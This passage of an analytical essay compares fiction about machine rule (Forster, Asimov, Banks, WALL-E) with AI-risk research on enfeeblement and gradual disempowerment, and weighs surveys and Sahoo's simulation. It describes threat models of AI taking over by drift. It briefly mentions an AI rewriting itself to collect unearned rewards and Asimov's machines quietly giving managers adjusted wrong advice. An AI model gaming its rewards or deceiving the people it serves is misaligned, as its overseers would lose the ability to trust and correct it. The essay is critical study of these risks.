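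Russell starts from the effort it takes to keep a civilisation going. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings, or ten years each if roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. He thinks they did it mainly because they had to, since civilisation would collapse if no one learned how it works. Schools, grades and Nobel prizes grew up around that need. If machines did all the work, the need would disappear, and Russell expects the habit of learning would decay quickly unless people took steps to preserve it. He doesn't trust natural curiosity to be enough, and points to children who supposedly grew up among wolves and never took an interest in poetry or physics.

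Russell took the daily life in the cells from Forster. Machines look after everyone, and people spend their time on remote lectures, so Russell jokes that Forster invented the online course in 1909. He also says that no one in the story has a useful job, which is a slight exaggeration, because Forster includes an air-ship attendant and people who tend the Machine. In this answer, Russell leaves out the breakdown that gives the story its title. He counts a human race without purpose as a disaster in its own right, alongside nuclear war and climate change, even if the machines keep working.

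Russell uses Asimov differently, as an example of a design to improve on. His first principle is that a machine's only purpose should be to satisfy human preferences. He says this makes Asimov's law that a robot must protect itself "strictly unnecessary", because a machine that is useful to people already has a reason to stay in working order. He also thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, just as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces. Campbell's Machine leaves the Earth for a similar reason, but nothing in Russell's answer suggests he was thinking of Campbell.

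The podcast's list of works discussed also includes Banks's Culture novels. This is poor evidence that they influenced Russell, since the host, Robert Wiblin, might have brought them up, or Russell might have mentioned them to disagree.

### *WALL-E* becomes the standard example

Later writers on enfeeblement have preferred *WALL-E* to Forster. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that an AI whose only goal is to be helpful could still do harm. His example is the film, whose people are "too weak to walk" and depend on machines for everything. He suggests that this future may be closer than it seems, because many people can hardly find their way around their own neighbourhood without a phone map, and two-thirds of respondents to a 2021 survey couldn't spell "separate".

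The spelling survey doesn't show a decline, because Hendrycks gives no earlier figure to compare it with. His account of how people could lose control to machines that only do what they are told is more useful. AIs might make the world more complicated while people become less capable, until people can no longer manage it. Or events might move so fast that people have to hand over important decisions to keep up.

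Hendrycks returned to the film in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues. They put more weight on competition, and argue that a company that kept its human workers would fare no better than a clothing maker that kept its hand looms. Once companies had replaced their workers, people would have less reason to learn anything, and would end up in "a scenario not unlike the one depicted in the film WALL-E". The film illustrates the outcome they describe but not its cause, since *WALL-E* has almost no competition and a single company, Buy n Large, runs everything.

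Grey and Segerie (2025) mention *WALL-E* more casually in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter. They describe enfeeblement as a long series of small decisions to let AI do something, each sensible by itself. They add that readers who have seen *WALL-E* might find that the outcome "somewhat represents the humans from that film". The comparison helps readers picture the outcome, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

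These four borrowings may not be independent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites Russell's book for the idea of enfeeblement and names *WALL-E* in the next sentence. Grey and Segerie cite work by Hendrycks in the part of their chapter that mentions the film. One comparison by Russell may have passed from author to author, although millions of people have seen *WALL-E* and any of these writers could have thought of the comparison alone.

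These passages all describe the passengers in *WALL-E*, and none mentions Captain McCrea or the autopilot. The film is an obvious choice for illustrating enfeeblement, but writers have used its portrayal of nominal authority much less.

### The cruise ship without the film

The idea of enfeeblement can appear without the stories that first illustrated it. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026), a short conference paper, quotes Russell's warning that people could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", but doesn't mention *WALL-E* or any other story in the main text. Someone who read only this paper would see a likeness to the film, but would have to follow the reference to Russell's *Human Compatible* to find the connection.

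Russell says people stand to lose knowledge and independence. Rousse thinks this misjudges the loss, because people could also lose the ability to care about anything. Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that need practice. One is receptivity, which means letting something unexpected strike you as important. Another is putting a vague concern into words that other people can act on. People also need to commit to a project or a person without a guarantee of success, and to keep up the requests and promises through which they look after things together.

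An assistant that always picks the best option gives people no chance to practise these skills. Rousse thinks dating apps and online shops already do some of this by offering a ready-made menu of choices. Rousse would judge an AI system by whether it helps people work out what matters to them or does that work for them.

This is closer to Forster than Russell's version was, though Rousse doesn't cite Forster. Forster's Vashti is an educated and busy lecturer, but she would rather not look at the Himalayas. A test of her receptivity would reveal a problem that a test of her knowledge might miss.

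### Amodei and the machines that watch

Rousse cites "Machines of caring grace", a 2024 essay by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Its title plays on Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" (1967), which imagines a meadow where animals and computers live in harmony and people, free of work, return to nature. Readers still disagree about whether Brautigan meant it sincerely.

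A few weeks before Winograd's essay appeared, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay named after the poem. Amodei describes how powerful AI might cure diseases, reduce poverty and support democracy if things go well. He omits the first words of Brautigan's title, "All Watched Over by", which put the machines in charge.

Near the end of the essay, Amodei discusses *The Player of Games* (1988), one of Banks's Culture novels. Its hero visits a cruel empire that chooses its rulers through an elaborate game, and beats the emperor with a style of play that reflects the Culture's outlook. Amodei writes that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy", because fairness and co-operation tend to bring people onto the same side.

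Amodei names Banks's *The Player of Games* openly and explains what he takes from it. He adopts the novel's moral, that decent values win, but leaves out its politics. In the novel, the Culture's machines arrange that win. They choose the player, manoeuvre him into going, and use his victory to bring down the empire, and the player learns much of this only afterwards.

Amodei doesn't mention Banks in the part of his essay closest to machine rule. He suggests several ways people might live once their labour has lost its value, including an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people. The AIs would reward whatever they thought worth rewarding, based on judgment that ultimately came from human values. This resembles the Culture more closely than anything in his passage about the game. Amodei offers it only as a guess, and he may not have had the novels in mind.

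He also says he wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage, because talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take the subject less seriously. A writer who felt this more strongly might have drawn on the same books without naming them.

### A passage that people quoted word for word

One well-documented borrowing is from non-fiction, a long manifesto against technology that appeared in the American press in September 1995. Theodore Kaczynski, its author, had killed three people and injured 23 with bombs, partly to get it published. In one passage, he argues that people will drift into depending on machines until they "have no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions", without deliberately handing over power or losing it to a machine revolt.

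In Kaczynski's scenario, as society's problems become more complex and machines become more intelligent, people let machines make more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too difficult for any human to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted the passage in a 1999 book. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it there and didn't realise who had written it until he turned the page. He condemned Kaczynski's crimes but thought this reasoning had some merit, and quoted it in his 2000 *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also quoted it in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), to show what could go wrong even if engineers managed to give a superintelligent machine good values.

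The passage is easy to trace because each writer copied it and named the source. People who use a story rarely copy its words. They summarize the plot in a sentence or mention the title, and if they leave out the title, there may be nothing to trace.

Alongside Kaczynski, Yampolskiy quotes two other warnings on the subject. One is from Asimov's non-fiction book *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), which asks whether people will "come to depend on our machines witlessly" and whether civilisation will then collapse. This is closer to Forster's story than to Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which the Machines keep civilisation running very well. Yampolskiy's reference list also includes Asimov's robot story "Runaround" (1942), so he knew Asimov's fiction but chose the non-fiction here.

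The other is by J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI, who expects competition to make human government obsolete once some nations let machines govern them. He suggests that the old human offices might survive as "ceremonial figureheads", as many monarchies did when their countries became democracies. This is almost exactly Ching's position in Shanghai, but Hall takes the comparison from history rather than from fiction.

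Kaczynski's wording also has a close parallel in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. He begins one sentence with "As society and the problems that face it become more and more complex", and Hendrycks and his colleagues begin one with "As society's challenges become ever more complex and fast-paced". Both sentences then describe machines growing more intelligent and people giving up more and more of their decisions or functions. Both texts contrast a slow drift with a sudden seizure of power and use the phrase "effective control". But the paper's reference list includes neither Kaczynski nor Joy.

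This likeness is much more specific than most, and a common source seems quite possible, but the likeness doesn't prove that anyone consulted the manifesto. Kurzweil and Joy had made the argument familiar, and people can remember the structure of a sentence without remembering where they read it. Butler's treatise and Alfvén's narrator had also each made part of the argument before Kaczynski did.

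### When a scenario only looks like a story

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, includes a scenario that resembles *The Machine Stops*. AI runs a fully automated world with factories that humans can't understand. Then the AI stops working, and people have to rebuild what they can by hand. They may fall back to a primitive way of life amid widespread violence.

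The account of this failure doesn't name Forster, and its details fit several stories about equally well. The sudden loss of a worldwide system resembles the failure of both Forster's Machine and Alfvén's computer network. One suggested cause is that the AI alters itself to receive unlimited rewards for doing nothing useful, which happens in neither story. Another is that it expects the future to be so bad that it chooses to switch itself off, rather like Multivac in "All the Troubles of the World". These resemblances don't establish which of the three stories its authors had read, if any.

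Sometimes an author's other work makes a connection to fiction more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes armies and markets that come to rely on AI because anyone without it would lose. It stresses that AI's power doesn't come from "any outright seizure". Butler's treatise had used the same reasoning about people who neglected their machinery. There is no sign of Butler in the paper, but two years earlier Hendrycks had used *WALL-E* to illustrate dependence on machines.

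*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI by Critch and Russell, has a similar link to Forster's "The Machine Stops", which Russell had praised three years earlier. It describes a group of automated industries that supply one another in a closed loop and need no human workers or customers. Critch and Russell compare this group to the oil industry, but expect it to be able to act much faster. If people came to depend on such an industry to survive, they could not easily get rid of it even when it began to harm them. But Critch had published a version of the closed loop under his own name in 2021, so the idea is less likely to have come from Russell's reading of Forster.

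Critch and Russell also tell short invented stories to show how each kind of risk might develop, and Hendrycks does the same in both of his 2023 papers. In one of his stories, a trustworthy laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a reasonable price. Fiction may have influenced how these writers present their scenarios more than what the scenarios contain.

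The closest thing to a literary source for Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) is T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" (1925), which has no machines in it. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could slowly carry society away from what people really want. He calls this "going out with a whimper", which recalls Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used "whimpers" as a name for slow catastrophes in 2002, so Christiano could have picked up the word from him.

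*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, comes closer to Asimov. In one of its two endings, American officials keep their posts but increasingly defer to an AI adviser, and machines later kill nearly everyone. For a while, these officials are in much the same position as Asimov's Co-ordinators. But someone could imagine such officials without having read "The Evitable Conflict", simply from watching managers come to rely on computer forecasts.

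### What silence can show

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the slow loss of human influence its present name. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could remove this need. This is broadly the future that Butler and Alfvén described, but the paper's review of related work discusses no fiction, and its roughly seventy references include no novels, stories or films.

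Kulveit and colleagues do, however, cite Russell's *Human Compatible*, Hendrycks's paper on natural selection and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, each of which names one of the stories. They also cite the report by Critch and Krueger, which cites the talk in which Turing cited *Erewhon*. Ideas from fiction could easily have reached Kulveit and colleagues through these works, even if none of them had read Butler.

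The absence of a story from a paper is weak evidence about where its idea came from. Academic authors usually cite evidence and arguments rather than stories. They may also worry, as Amodei did, that science fiction will put readers off, or they may have forgotten a book they read at fifteen. Suppose that 100 of 200 authors had drawn on a story, and that 80 of those 100 left it out of their papers. The other 100 would have had no story to mention, so 180 authors in all would mention none. Of those 180, 44 per cent would have drawn on a story, compared with 50 per cent of the full 200.

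When a paper doesn't mention fiction, that is better evidence of what its argument rests on than of whether fiction influenced it. Kulveit and colleagues appeal to the share of national income that goes to workers, and to the history of states that extended rights because they needed educated citizens. Their argument would be equally strong whether or not they had read Asimov.

An odd detail that an author had no other reason to include would be better evidence of an unacknowledged borrowing. Scholars who compare manuscripts rely on shared mistakes for the same reason, since two scribes are unlikely to invent the same error. People who think about automation for long enough will probably arrive at the idea of dependence on machines without reading it in fiction. A machine that gives each manager slightly wrong advice, to allow for how far that manager usually disobeys, is a much more peculiar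 idea. If it appeared in a scenario that cited no source, it would be reasonable to suspect that the author had read "The Evitable Conflict".

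## Have the stories helped or misled people who plan for AI?

"Gradual Disempowerment," by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a future that rests on many of the same assumptions as Butler's and Asimov's stories, so readers can use it to check the stories one assumption at a time. The novelists described the figureheads well but were less accurate about what holds power behind them, because novelists usually give the machine a plan, and gradual disempowerment can happen without one.

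### Why states look after people

Voting is the most visible way citizens influence a government, but Kulveit and colleagues think the government's need for its people may matter more. It needs their taxes, so it has a reason to keep them skilled and productive. It needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, so it can't do too much harm to the population they come from. It also needs officials and judges, who use their own judgment when applying the law.

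A "rentier state" lives mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, rather than taxes, so it needs its people less. Its rulers can pay the army and the leading families to stay loyal, and have less reason to listen to anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could put any government in a similar position.

Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 it raises from taxes on people's work. If it neglects the schools and earnings eventually fall by a quarter, it loses $20. If automated companies later supply $90 of every $100 and workers only $10, the same fall in earnings loses it $2.50. The government then has less financial reason to fund schools, so a finance minister could cut their budget without being any crueller than before.

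Automation would also weaken the other two ties. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could stop a protest early, without wondering whether the police would obey. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, the laws might become too complicated for citizens to use without their own AI. Elections would continue and politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing ones mean.

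Oil states are the best real-world evidence for this argument, but they support it only in part. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it still is one, so institutions can outlast some of the pressures that built them. But Norway still taxes its people and needs them to staff its hospitals and army, and there is no example yet of a country that doesn't need its people at all.

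Kulveit and colleagues warn that paying everyone an income from the profits of AI, an obvious remedy, would only move the problem. The state would gain power over people who depended on its payments while those people were losing their influence over the state.

### A handover that nobody decides on

In fictional handovers, somebody usually agrees to the change. Aurora accepts a free trial, and Alfvén's ministers approve a wiring diagram. Kulveit and colleagues describe a handover driven by competition rather than by such a decision. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its economy and defence fears falling behind its rivals. Butler's account is closer to this than any of the later writers' accounts.

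Something like this is already happening in offices. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026. Nearly a third of those with jobs said their job required them to use AI. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said people adopt it because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us", though the last of those reasons doesn't sound much like agreement.

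People's answers about whether AI should govern depend heavily on the question pollsters ask. The Pew Research Center asked a random-sample panel of 5,023 adults what role AI should play in "making decisions about how to govern the country" (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Sixty per cent said none at all, 23 per cent wanted a small role and 4 per cent a big one.

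A few months later, a poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 seemed to show something very different. According to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 41 per cent would support giving AI control of most policy, 49 per cent would oppose it, and the rest were unsure. The question, printed in The Washington Times (2025), began "If AI continues to improve" and asked about a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give it to an advanced AI system.

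These voters were younger than Pew's sample, and the opening words prompted them to imagine a better machine than the ones they knew. The Heartland Institute, a free-market campaigning group, sponsored the poll and regards the result as a dangerous sign. The poll gave respondents no option between human lawmakers and the machine.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. It used an online panel and two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, so the results don't represent any country's public. Almost 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, has reported nearly the same figure for a similar question about governments. But when CIP asked how people would like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that would decide for them, while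 half chose an AI that would help them understand the issues and leave the decision to them.

For every person who wanted AI to decide, about ten thought it could decide better. When CIP asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 66 per cent still said it should never set the rules everyone lives under, so doubts about its accuracy don't seem to be what holds them back.

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan and found the same preference for help. People in both countries were more willing to let AI assist members of parliament than replace them, and the British resisted replacement especially strongly. People who trusted their government were more accepting of AI. Heartland's Donald Kendal had explained the American result in nearly the opposite way, saying that young people turn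 to AI because their institutions have failed them. The samples differ too much to settle which explanation is right, and both could be true in different places.

Sharing power with an AI may give away more than people expect. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of respondents would approve of giving politicians 75 per cent of the weight in a decision and AI 25 per cent. Suppose a parliament did this with 75 politicians and an AI that cast 25 votes as a block. The AI's side would win whenever at least 26 politicians voted with it. To outvote it, 51 of the 75 would have to vote together, a majority of more than two-thirds, which politicians rarely reach.

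People are also less keen on machine government when they vote. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* mentions an "AI Mayor" candidate who received only 516 votes in a 2022 election.

These surveys suggest that an open proposal to put machines in charge would fail nearly everywhere. That is only partly reassuring, because people are defending the final decision, and gradual disempowerment formally leaves it with them. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one person in ten would let AI make an unsupervised final decision about parole, a loan or a job, yet the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 per cent in under two years. The public in Alfvén's story also began by handing over only the bookkeeping.

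### Good machines and a bad result

Byerley could wonder what the Machines wanted, but that question has no useful answer in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, because no single system is in charge. Instead, a great many systems each do the task somebody gave them.

A city might use three AI systems. The first plans the buses and drops a route with few passengers. The second values property and lowers its valuations on the streets that lost their bus. Families who can afford to move leave, and the third, which allocates school places, recommends closing the half-empty school. After ten years the neighbourhood has badly declined. Each system followed its instructions, and an inspector who tested any one of them would have found nothing wrong.

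A few writers came close to this. Lem's machine ruins a population's fertility while sincerely reporting everything it knows, and Forster's Central Committee yields to a pressure that nobody can trace. But most of the famous stories lead readers to ask whether the machine means well. That habit is risky for planners because they may focus on checking each machine for bad intentions, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that making every AI system do what its designers intended would not be enough to prevent the drift.

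The question is still worth asking, because an AI with harmful aims would also be dangerous. But in the city with the empty school, somebody would need to monitor the neighbourhood as well as the software.

### Is the loss really permanent?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a simulation to try to estimate when people would gradually lose power to AI. It is set in a future with artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In this future, AI systems direct money and attention to the most visible crisis. Experts in slow, dull problems are moved to emergencies or leave, so institutions become worse at questioning the AI systems and hand them more decisions. Meanwhile, people still vote and budgets are still allocated.

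The central quantity is human capacity, meaning the ability of institutions to challenge and change what AI recommends. If *C* is this year's capacity and *D* is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, next year's capacity is *C* × (1 − 0.08*D*), or *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09) if people aren't using their capacity. An institution that delegates everything therefore loses 17 per cent of its capacity each year. If it starts at 100, it has about 69 left after two years.

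In the simulation, capacity falls past the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Two safeguards, a formal way to contest AI decisions and a guarantee of some attention to important but unexciting problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. No one has observed this process in a real government, and the figures depend heavily on the two yearly rates of loss. At 3 and 2 per cent instead of 8 and 9, the point of no return comes after 40 to 50 years, and at 15 per cent each it comes after 8 to 12.

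Sahoo stresses that the ending is the same every time, but this is largely because the equation allows capacity to fall or stay level, never to rise. It cannot account for a government training new analysts, for example. The dates also depend on where the point of no return lies. An institution losing 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year drops below half its original capacity within four years, but takes about sixteen to drop below a twentieth.

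Sahoo also checks the idea against American budgets, reporting that federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86 to about 52 per cent of all federal spending. These figures can't all be right, since the federal government spends several trillion dollars a year and $92 billion is less than 2 per cent of that.

A more useful idea in the paper is what Sahoo calls "legitimacy laundering". An institution opens a public register where people can object to AI decisions. They see their objections listed and apparently reviewed, so they trust the system more, and they fail to notice that the auditors are also AI systems and that hardly any objection succeeds. Vashti faces a similar arrangement in "The Machine Stops", where she has to send her complaint about the Committee of the Mending Apparatus through the Committee itself.

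Kulveit and colleagues also expect the loss to be global and effectively permanent. They argue that cruel or incompetent regimes in the past eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but a state that ran on machines could fail to meet those needs and survive.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a stricter standard: anyone who claims that people have permanently lost power must show that every realistic way of regaining it has closed. Delegating even a great many decisions doesn't meet that standard by itself, because people may still be able to replace the system or have institutions that can revise the arrangement. Sahoo's equation assumes that the ways back have closed, and Kulveit and colleagues make this plausible without establishing it.

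Forster's and Alfvén's stories suggest also checking whether machines can maintain themselves without people. A breakdown ends machine rule in Forster's story and interrupts it in Alfvén's, until the survivors get the computers working again. Permanent machine rule would need machines that can mine copper, repair power stations and build their own replacements for centuries without human help, which is much harder than advising a minister. People could lose their influence long before machines could do all that, but if the machines still needed engineers, the engineers would have some bargaining power.

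### Where are the opponents?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks these scenarios leave out politics. They show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually behaved. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička argues that feedback runs only one way in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues. Each loss of influence leads to the next, and none makes people angry enough to reverse it.

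Jedlička expects a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier displaced workers did. The conflict could start before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological breakthrough, and that may delay or prevent the breakthrough.

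The novelists do include opponents. Asimov has the Society for Humanity, Vonnegut has the Ghost Shirts, and Forster has Kuno, who climbs out through a ventilation shaft. They may have put these opponents in only for the plot, but including them could still make the novelists more realistic than the planners.

Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and unite to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. A better reply follows from their own account of the state. Protest works when the protesters can withhold something other people need. The Hollywood writers could stop production because the studios needed scripts. If people do 60 per cent of a country's work and half of them strike, 30 per cent of the work stops. If they do 4 per cent, the same strike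 stops 2 per cent, and the government can probably wait for it to end.

So people who make this reply can accept that there will be opponents, even millions of them, and still expect them to lose. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising may strengthen the order it attacked. Most of the opponents in the fiction lose too, but that proves nothing because the writers chose the outcome.

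The reply is weakest on timing, because people may object while they are still needed, as the writers did. Half of Pew's respondents felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. In the Rutgers surveys, the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 per cent in under two years. If these feelings lead to laws and contracts soon enough, people could protect their position before they lose the means to do so. Kulveit and colleagues also believe there is still time to intervene.

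Opposition would probably have to succeed in several large countries, because a country that held back alone might fall behind the rest. Still, Jedlička points out that the European Union, China and the United States already treat AI very differently. If some of them keep people in charge for longer, the loss of control will not be global, and the others can learn from them.

| Question | Most of the fiction | Kulveit and colleagues | Danger in relying on the fiction |
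|---|---|---|---|
| How does power pass to machines? | Somebody accepts an offer or approves a plan | Competition rewards everyone who delegates | Waiting for a proposal to vote against |
| Who rules? | One machine, or the people behind it | Many systems with separate tasks | Looking for a ruler to question |
| What goes wrong? | The machine's aim is mistaken, or too narrow | Systems that each work as intended add up to a bad result | Testing the machines only one at a time |
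| Who resists? | A few people, from the start | Few people, and with less and less effect | Little; here the fiction may be the better guide |
| Can people get power back? | Sometimes, often by a single act | Probably not, after a certain point | Relying on a switch |

### Is a story evidence of anything?

When a story matches a serious scenario, the match only weakly supports either one. Asimov would have written "The Evitable Conflict" in 1950 whether or not machines eventually run economies, so the story's existence is not evidence that they will.

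Nick Bostrom warned in 2002 of "good-story bias". People get most of their ideas about the future from novels and films, so futures that make good stories seem more realistic than they are. Hardly any films show humanity suddenly dying out without warning and without being replaced, though Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots.

Gradual disempowerment also makes a poor film, because it has no villain or battle and consists mainly of a long series of sensible purchases. Anyone who takes Bostrom's warning seriously should suspect that they underrate this scenario. The warning also gives reason to doubt the neater parts of the stories, such as the machine with a single fatal weak point.

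Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a related complaint in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". People who discussed AI kept bringing up *The Terminator* or Asimov's robot stories as if they had happened. A revolution that a historian cites did happen, whereas a writer chose every event in a story, and none of those events comes with a probability. Yudkowsky also worried that even people who reject a film's picture of AI start from its robots and adjust from there.

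Detail adds to the problem. A future in which AI advises ministers is at least as likely as one in which AI advises ministers and secretly ruins its opponents, because the first includes the second. But the second is a better story, and readers will find it easier to picture. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about popular accounts in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on its makers. A machine can do harm without being conscious or hostile, so these accounts can leave people watching for the wrong signs.

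All of this also applies to scenarios, where the writer chooses what happens too. If a simulation includes no way to regain capacity, its ending is settled in advance, much as a novel's is. But Sahoo prints the equation, so a reader can find the missing term and add it, whereas it would be much harder to find the line in *Player Piano* that makes the revolt fail.

### Does fiction change what people want?

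Experiments suggest that fiction can shift political views, though not always for long. In an experiment published in 2020, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues gave some American readers short stories about climate change and others an unrelated story. The climate stories had small immediate effects on beliefs about global warming, but the researchers could no longer detect these effects a month later.

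In 2018 the political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris reported experiments with *The Hunger Games* and *Divergent*, two series in which young people rebel against an oppressive government. They randomly assigned people to read an extract and watch film scenes from one of the series, or to do neither. Those who saw the fiction were about eight percentage points more likely to say that violent protest or armed rebellion could be justified. If this effect lasts and carries over to stories about machines, fiction might itself produce some of the opposition that Jedlička expects.

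Also in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, a subject closer to AI, after reminding some of them of science fiction. People who had seen many frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened that opposition among the heaviest viewers of science fiction. The link with viewing habits is only a correlation, and people who already distrust armed robots may choose different films.

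These experiments tested members of the public rather than officials, and none used a story about quiet machine rule, so they can't show whether Forster's fiction has ever changed a policy. Films about robot armies don't seem to have determined what most people fear. Among the Americans who told Kennedy and colleagues that AI's risks to society are high, 27 per cent gave the weakening of human abilities and connections as a reason, and 17 per cent gave the difficulty of controlling AI. The most common worry is closer to Vashti's dependence on the Machine than to an attack by Skynet, but people could easily have got it from daily life, such as watching their children do homework, rather than from fiction.

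### What a planner can take from them

Stories are more useful for exposing assumptions than for estimating probabilities. Many plans for AI in government rely on a rule such as "an official must approve every decision". That rule offers little protection if the official is like Ching, who approves everything and can't recall what the plant makes. Asimov adds the less obvious problem that a refusal might make no difference because the system accounts for it.

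A government could check this without accepting Susan Calvin's theory. Suppose an office receives 1,000 recommendations from an AI in a year and rejects 40. The government could find out what happened to those 40. If 35 of them later took effect in a slightly different form, the office has much less power than its rejection rate suggests.

Stories can also make slow change visible. An official who serves for four years may see one task pass to a machine, and it will probably look like a good idea. Alfvén's readers see the clerks, the judges and the government lose their work within a couple of hundred pages, so they notice a trend that none of the characters could see from any one change.

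Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure that direction in real institutions, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Sahoo proposes counting how often people challenge AI recommendations, and treats a fall in that number as a sign that they are losing the ability to object. A fall could also mean that the recommendations have improved. In Forster's story, Vashti stops complaining about the sigh in her music because she has grown used to it, even though the music is getting worse. To tell the difference, anyone who counts complaints should also count faults, and get the figures from someone other than the people responsible for repairs.
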